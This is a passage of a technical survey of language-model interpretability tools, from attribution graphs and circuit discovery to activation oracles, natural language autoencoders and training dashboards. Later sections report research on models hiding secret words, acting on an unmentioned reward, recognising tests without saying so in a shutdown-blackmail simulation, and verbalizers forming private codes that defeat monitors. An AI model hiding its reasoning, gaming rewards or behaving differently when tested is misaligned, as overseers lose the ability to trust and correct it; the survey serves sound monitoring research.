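On the Mary and John task, the routes contained most of the heads that patching had found, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita could remove these general-purpose heads by subtracting the routes for contrasting prompts, but then the method again requires a contrast. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both methods, likewise describes the routes as larger and more generic than patching circuits. However, the method is much faster, taking 5 seconds on a task for which ACDC's developers had reported 8 minutes.

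The score measures closeness to the sum at one point in the model, not the effect on the final answer. A head can therefore be important to the route without favouring "Mary" over "John". The method also gives a score of zero to vectors that oppose the total, such as (0, −1) in the example, so a head that suppresses an answer, like head C, may be left out.

### Replacing the model with learned features

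Tracing a prediction through heads and layers shows where information travelled but little about its content, because each head or layer has many functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trace the prediction through learned features and call the result an attribution graph.

Their features come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input. Its features can therefore stand in for the network's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

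$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted output at layer $\ell$. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the team trained a transcoder with 30 million features. About 235 of them are active at each token.

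Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the two may match more often on ordinary text.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three adjustments. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. They hold the attention weights at the values from the original run, and they do the same for the scaling factors in the normalisation. The adjusted model reproduces every activation and logit exactly on that prompt, and one feature's effect on another becomes a simple multiplication. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the value

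$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between the two, including those through the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

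With invented numbers, the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin" could look like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 48% |
| say a capital | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% |
| error term | | | 0.3 | 12% |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 100% |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph by measuring each node's influence on the output. It converts the edges into shares, as in the last column, ignoring their signs. It then multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results. Suppose "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the final "Austin" logit. The path through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14, and the path that skips "Texas" has 0.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05. The influence of "Dallas" through these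 two paths is about 0.19.

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues show what different settings do to the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph explains. Error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained.

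The researchers then read the feature pages and group similar features by hand into supernodes. In the simplified Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

### Testing the Dallas graph

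The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

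The most convincing test suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from an internal representation of the state. The test does not show how much the memorised link contributes when the features are left unchanged.

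The other tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The intervention method fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention weights fixed during interventions and usually reported the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They chose their labels and groups before seeing any results, which makes it harder to tailor the explanation to the data.

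Sometimes the output only partly fits the graph. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features handles the last digits and another estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between many pairs of features in the graph with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded similarly. The differences grew with every further layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

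### When attribution graphs are uninformative

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Many failures come from the fixed attention weights. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the interesting part, why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

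Error terms can dominate the graph on unusual text. Haiku refused a request in scrambled capitals for password-stealing software, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which matters when a model answers because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

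*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem. It explains attention weights in terms of pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, and adds these explanations to the graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a graph generator from the research group OpenMOSS that also traces attention.

### circuit-tracer

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders could not repeat this work on the same model. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library that generates attribution graphs for open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *circuit-tracer*. It lets users find, view, label and test a circuit.

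The user supplies a prompt, and the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, the same measure as in the patching example. The viewer's four panes show the whole graph, the selected node's strongest connections, its feature page, and a workspace for pinning and grouping nodes. The user can then set any feature to a new value and rerun the model. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser, without installation.

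*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the library, reports that tracing took seconds on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two on one with 14 billion. The study limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Training the transcoders takes far more computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Most users therefore depend on transcoders that others have published. The package page for *circuit-tracer* now lists sets for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

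Many of these sets use a separate transcoder for each layer, which is easier to train but produces longer paths. In one comparison, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one, partly because the per-layer graph had a chain of near-identical "Copenhagen" features where the cross-layer graph had one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model actually repeats the step in each layer.

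Researchers still group features by hand, which is slow. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically but found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce the manual work.

### Explaining where each head attends

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. Its method, ACC++, needs one run of the original model and no transcoder or altered prompt.

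ACC++ takes the outputs of earlier components at each of the two positions a head connects and splits them along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. It ranks the pieces by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

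A language model labels each signal based on sample texts, and users can browse the labels and their evidence in an interactive viewer. In the small GPT-2, 63% of the signals passed a statistical test of interpretability, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test compares a signal's strongest examples with random ones, so broad labels can pass, as they can for features.

Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt, using Gemma 2 2B. A feed-forward network in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas", and this head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Their account has no separate "Texas" step. This is compatible with the Haiku result, because the models differ and ACC++ does not trace what caused a feed-forward network's output, so it would miss the "Texas" step if those networks convert Dallas to Texas and then to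 Austin. The method used on Haiku does trace feed-forward computation, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

### CircuitKIT: from discovery to evaluation

Different research groups publish their circuit-finding programs in incompatible formats, which makes the results hard to compare. Seth and colleagues' toolkit, CircuitKIT, puts 13 discovery methods behind one interface and saves their results in a common format. Six of the methods have been tested on several model families, and the other seven only on GPT-2. The toolkit can build the altered prompts from a user's own table of questions and answers, and two of its methods don't need altered prompts.

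The same saved circuit then goes into six checks of its quality and seven modules that put it to use, for instance to prune the model or fine-tune only part of it. One common check is a faithfulness score. The researcher disables everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains:

$$f=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{empty}}}$$

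In the Mary and John example, the full model scores 3. If replacing every component with its value from the altered prompt gives −3, and the circuit alone gives 2.4, the faithfulness score is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9.

Researchers can disable a component by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so CircuitKIT reports several checks instead of a single score.

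### Whether a circuit holds for other prompts

A high faithfulness score does not mean that the model uses one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
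|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. Nearly all its edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. Someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a shared mechanism.

A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with active and passive sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. Some failures may be artifacts of the method, which limited each circuit to 5% of the model's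 edges and may have narrowly excluded useful ones.

Franco and colleagues' traces suggest how such differences arise. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on the wording. In GPT-2, the same head copied the right name in both groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, one signal marked it as the second item in a pair.

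An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it avoids mixing mechanisms but is hard to generalise from. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. As a middle course, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by how strongly they use each connection, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

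## Translating activations into sentences

To read an attribution graph, a person has to open dozens of feature pages and decide what each feature stands for. Two newer kinds of tool return ordinary prose. Like Patchscopes, both give one model's activation to a language model as input, but researchers train that language model for the task. An activation oracle answers a question the user types in, while a natural language autoencoder describes the activation without needing a question.

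### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study to answer questions about its activations. The user runs the original model on a text and saves activations from one layer. The prompt for the oracle then contains one placeholder token per activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved vector $v$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

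$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 10), the result is (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it discards the length of $v$.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some come from conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, so the researchers know the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone. Others come from seven classification datasets that the researchers turned into yes/no questions. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, and the right answer is already in the text.

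Researchers can label examples only for properties they can establish some other way. Nobody has labels for what a model was planning at a given token, so an oracle has to generalise to such questions from easier ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested this generalisation on Gemma models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%.

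These scores can be hard to interpret because an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The answer then reveals nothing that a reader of the prompt couldn't work out. Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out in one test by training models on facts about fictional people, then giving the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On three open models, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. The oracle therefore recovers some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, though not reliably.

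An oracle also tends to answer even when it has little evidence, since its training never rewards it for expressing doubt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. They add that the question itself helps the oracle guess a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" because the question suggested it, not because the activations show it.

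### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to work without questions or labels for what an activation means. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. It writes four or five short passages, totaling less than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from this text alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its state at the last token into the reconstructed vector.

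The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the feature list. Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, AV is the verbalizer, $z$ is the text it writes, and AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

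$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.40 and the NLA an error of 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70.

The verbalizer initially writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

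Opus 4.5 has no access to the activations, so the warm start trains the verbalizer on Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers say their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. But without a warm start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through the choice of words. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Suppose three descriptions give squared errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.20, so training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-started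 version.

The Claude NLAs ended with an FVE of 0.6–0.8. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known properties of the text and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Anthropic has released the training code and NLAs for open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. On Neuronpedia, visitors can generate explanations for several open models without installing anything.

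### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

An explanation may sound right without describing anything the model uses, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one with an intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, as earlier work with attribution graphs had found in Haiku 3.5.

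They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a direction for steering the model at the line break:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. For example, let $h$ be (3, 4), $\Delta$ be (0.06, −0.08) and $\alpha$ be 0.5. $\Delta$ has a length of only 0.1, but the formula stretches it to 2.5, half the length of $h$, and the result is (4.5, 2). The test therefore shows what a strong push in this direction does, even if the two reconstructions were nearly identical.

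At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

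The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used a system prompt to tell Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user message asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector of the same kind did. Since the edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used in its decision. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could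 not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken signs of test awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also represent the situation as a test without saying so. In a simulation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the NLA's explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

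To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model grade the explanations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

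In ten of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts for suspicion of being tested, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. A low rate means little by itself, because one false alarm per thousand explanations would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers set their noise floor at a similar rate after the method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can mistake a discussion of tests for a suspicion of being tested.

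Nobody can check these measurements against what the model really "believed". The researchers instead made three comparisons in which awareness ought to differ:

- **Tests and real use.** Explanations mentioned tests more often on evaluations than in ordinary use.
- **Steering.** Adding a "this is a test" direction to the model's activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
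- **Realistic wording.** After Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Adding the direction gave the least surprising result, because the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered. It would probably report the added direction even if the model never represented a test in normal use. The realism edits are more informative because they change only the user's prompt. But they also make the prompt look less like a benchmark, and some of the flagged explanations only noted that a task matched a benchmark's format, which a model can recognise without suspecting a test. Neither result shows that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour.

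In the blackmail test, however, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling 50 tokens from a long reply can miss the relevant passage, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the detection rate only to compare conditions, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

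Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested would take far fewer resources. The researchers prefer the NLA because the question could prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well.

### False details in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain invented details, which the researchers call confabulation. The rabbit explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

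They used Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to determine whether any single claim was true.

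The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and check important findings by other means. A later section describes how this approach helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. However, their evidence about accuracy comes entirely from claims about the input text. Claims about the model's plans or suspicions can't be checked against that text, and they may be more or less reliable than quotations from it.

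### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true sentence

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the reconstruction score doesn't depend on which words carry which meanings, as long as the verbalizer and reconstructor agree. For example, if the verbalizer swapped the words "tax" and "music" in its explanations and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a person would misread the explanations. No reconstruction score can therefore certify what a reader will learn.

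The warm start and the penalty on drift make such a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) instead scores the text with a second reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbalizer. Denamganaï tried an outside reconstructor on two open models. It did as well as the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, but the original did better on some tests for Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that the Gemma verbalizer and reconstructor had developed some private conventions.

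A text can also identify an activation without describing it correctly, even when every word has its usual meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares this problem to a model's written reasoning, which people may take for a report of how the model reached its answer. An explanation that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text concerns Korean royal history, and this may bring the reconstructor close to the right vector. The loss does not measure whether the sentence fits the true activation better than a similar false sentence would.

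An NLA's explanations also depend on its starting summaries. Denamganaï reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible claims. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, but judges rated about a tenth as many of its claims as plausible. Two NLAs can therefore both have a high FVE while describing the same activations very differently.

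### Independent tests

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's four released NLAs and retrained three on open models. The explanations were informative enough that a language model that saw only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the released NLAs' explanations. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but gave three different wrong names.

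These percentages probably overstate the errors. The judge compared claims with the text up to the activation, so it could mark a correct description of the model's plans as unsupported. For instance, the word "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line of the couplet.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The rate rose in the retrained NLAs. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which correlated with the FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96 during training. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither study suggests that better reconstruction alone will remove confabulation.

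Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training target. The reconstructor must output one vector, and its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. For example, if four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down, guessing "right" with no explanation gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. An explanation that narrows the options to right and left leaves errors of 0 and 4, which also average 2, so it receives no reward even though it is informative.

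Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", an explanation that excludes "up" now helps. Flow-NLA had a lower share of unsupported claims on all three models and was about as useful to readers:

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
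|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81% | 73% |

Most claims remained unsupported, and the new objective still doesn't reward truth directly.

Denamganaï asked whether an explanation helps a reader tell a true account from a similar false one. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a program wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two claims changed. A language model acting as judge then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. The score is the judge's improvement over its result with mismatched evidence, divided by the largest possible improvement. If the judge gets 0.40 with mismatched evidence and 0.55 with the real evidence, it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, for a score of 25%.

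| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma 3 12B | about 25% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens's top tokens | at most 7% |

Identifying the right conversation was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle, which received one general request instead of a question about the disputed claim.

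Explanations might score low on fine details partly because a single activation doesn't contain them. A second test addresses this by checking whether NLA explanations reveal when a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its influence. In this test, the translation lost information that the activations contained. Both models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, and outsiders can't run the same test on Anthropic's NLAs for Claude.

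### From investigation to monitoring

NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training and was using them mainly to investigate particular transcripts before a model's release. A later section covers automated auditing agents that use them.

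In December, Lindsey warned that checking a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. NLAs can do this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders or linear probes might be practical at a scale where NLAs are not.

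## Inspecting a model while it learns

Most of the tools described so far load a finished model. Inspecting a model during training can mean three things. A developer can watch a live run and stop or adjust it. A training program can record values such as gradients for someone to study later. Or a researcher can load checkpoints saved during the run and compare them, even years later.

A researcher can run a saved checkpoint on any text and compute any activation, but can't recover what happened between checkpoints. Logs recorded during training can cover every step, but they contain only the values someone chose to save. To change the outcome of a run, a researcher has to monitor it live.

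### What a training dashboard shows

TensorBoard is the dashboard that comes with TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks. The training program writes values to a log as it runs, and TensorBoard plots them in a browser. According to TensorFlow's *Get started with TensorBoard*, users can follow the loss and other metrics, the learning rate and the training speed. They can also view histograms of logged values such as weights, and the graph of the model's layers to check that they built it correctly. A separate dashboard displays any image, so users can add custom plots.

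These standard charts show when a run has stalled or become unstable, but little about what the model is learning. The loss is an average over many tokens, so it can fall while the model gets worse at something specific. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found an example in Pythia-160M. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. But at step 2,000, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one only 32% of the time, well below chance. To plot this accuracy too, a developer would have had to think of the task in advance.

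### RNNbow: which errors a network learns from

*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that shows where the gradients in a recurrent network come from. At the time, TensorBoard could plot gradients only as simple line and bar charts.

To train a recurrent network, a program unrolls it into one copy per token, all with the same weight matrix $W$, adds up the losses of all the predictions, and works backwards through the copies to calculate how changing $W$ would change the total. This is backpropagation through time. The gradient is a double sum:

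$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{t}\sum_{j\le t} g_{t,j}$$

Here $g_{t,j}$ is the part of the gradient that comes from the loss at token $t$ through the use of $W$ at step $j$. Training needs only the total, so ordinary software merges the parts during the computation. RNNbow keeps them separate, and Cashman and colleagues call them itemised gradients.

In their example, "The man bought a toy for his dog", the network has to remember "man" for five words to get "his" right. It can learn this only if the loss at "his" still produces a noticeable gradient at "man". In a network with a single hidden unit, each step back multiplies the gradient by $W$ and by the slope of the tanh function. If $W$ is 0.8 and the slope is 0.5, 40% remains after each step (assuming hidden states of similar size):

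| his | for | toy | a | bought | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

If 90% remained after each step, 59% would reach "man". The rapid shrinkage in the table is the vanishing gradient problem, which can prevent a recurrent network from learning long-range connections.

RNNbow displays a short stretch of training text with the network's predictions below it, green for correct and red for wrong. Each character has a stacked bar beneath it. The darkest segment shows the gradient from the loss at that character, and lighter segments show gradients from losses at later characters. When the user points at a segment, RNNbow highlights every other segment that comes from the same loss and redraws them in a row below. If the gradient is vanishing, the segments in this row shrink quickly towards the left. An overview chart shows the largest gradient in each recorded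 batch, so the user can jump to the text that changed the network most.

Cashman and colleagues tested RNNbow on a simple recurrent network with 100 hidden units that predicted the next character of Linux source code, in batches of 25 characters. Early in training the bars were mostly dark, so the updates came from losses at most two characters away. Later the bars were lighter, and the researchers conclude that the network was learning longer dependencies. The colours show that more distant losses were contributing to the updates, but nobody tested whether the network's predictions had begun to use more distant text.

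The largest gradient came late in training, when the network predicted "a" instead of an opening bracket in a `for` loop. Cashman and colleagues take this as a sign that the network needed more training. One mistake is little evidence for that, but it gives a developer a specific weakness to check.

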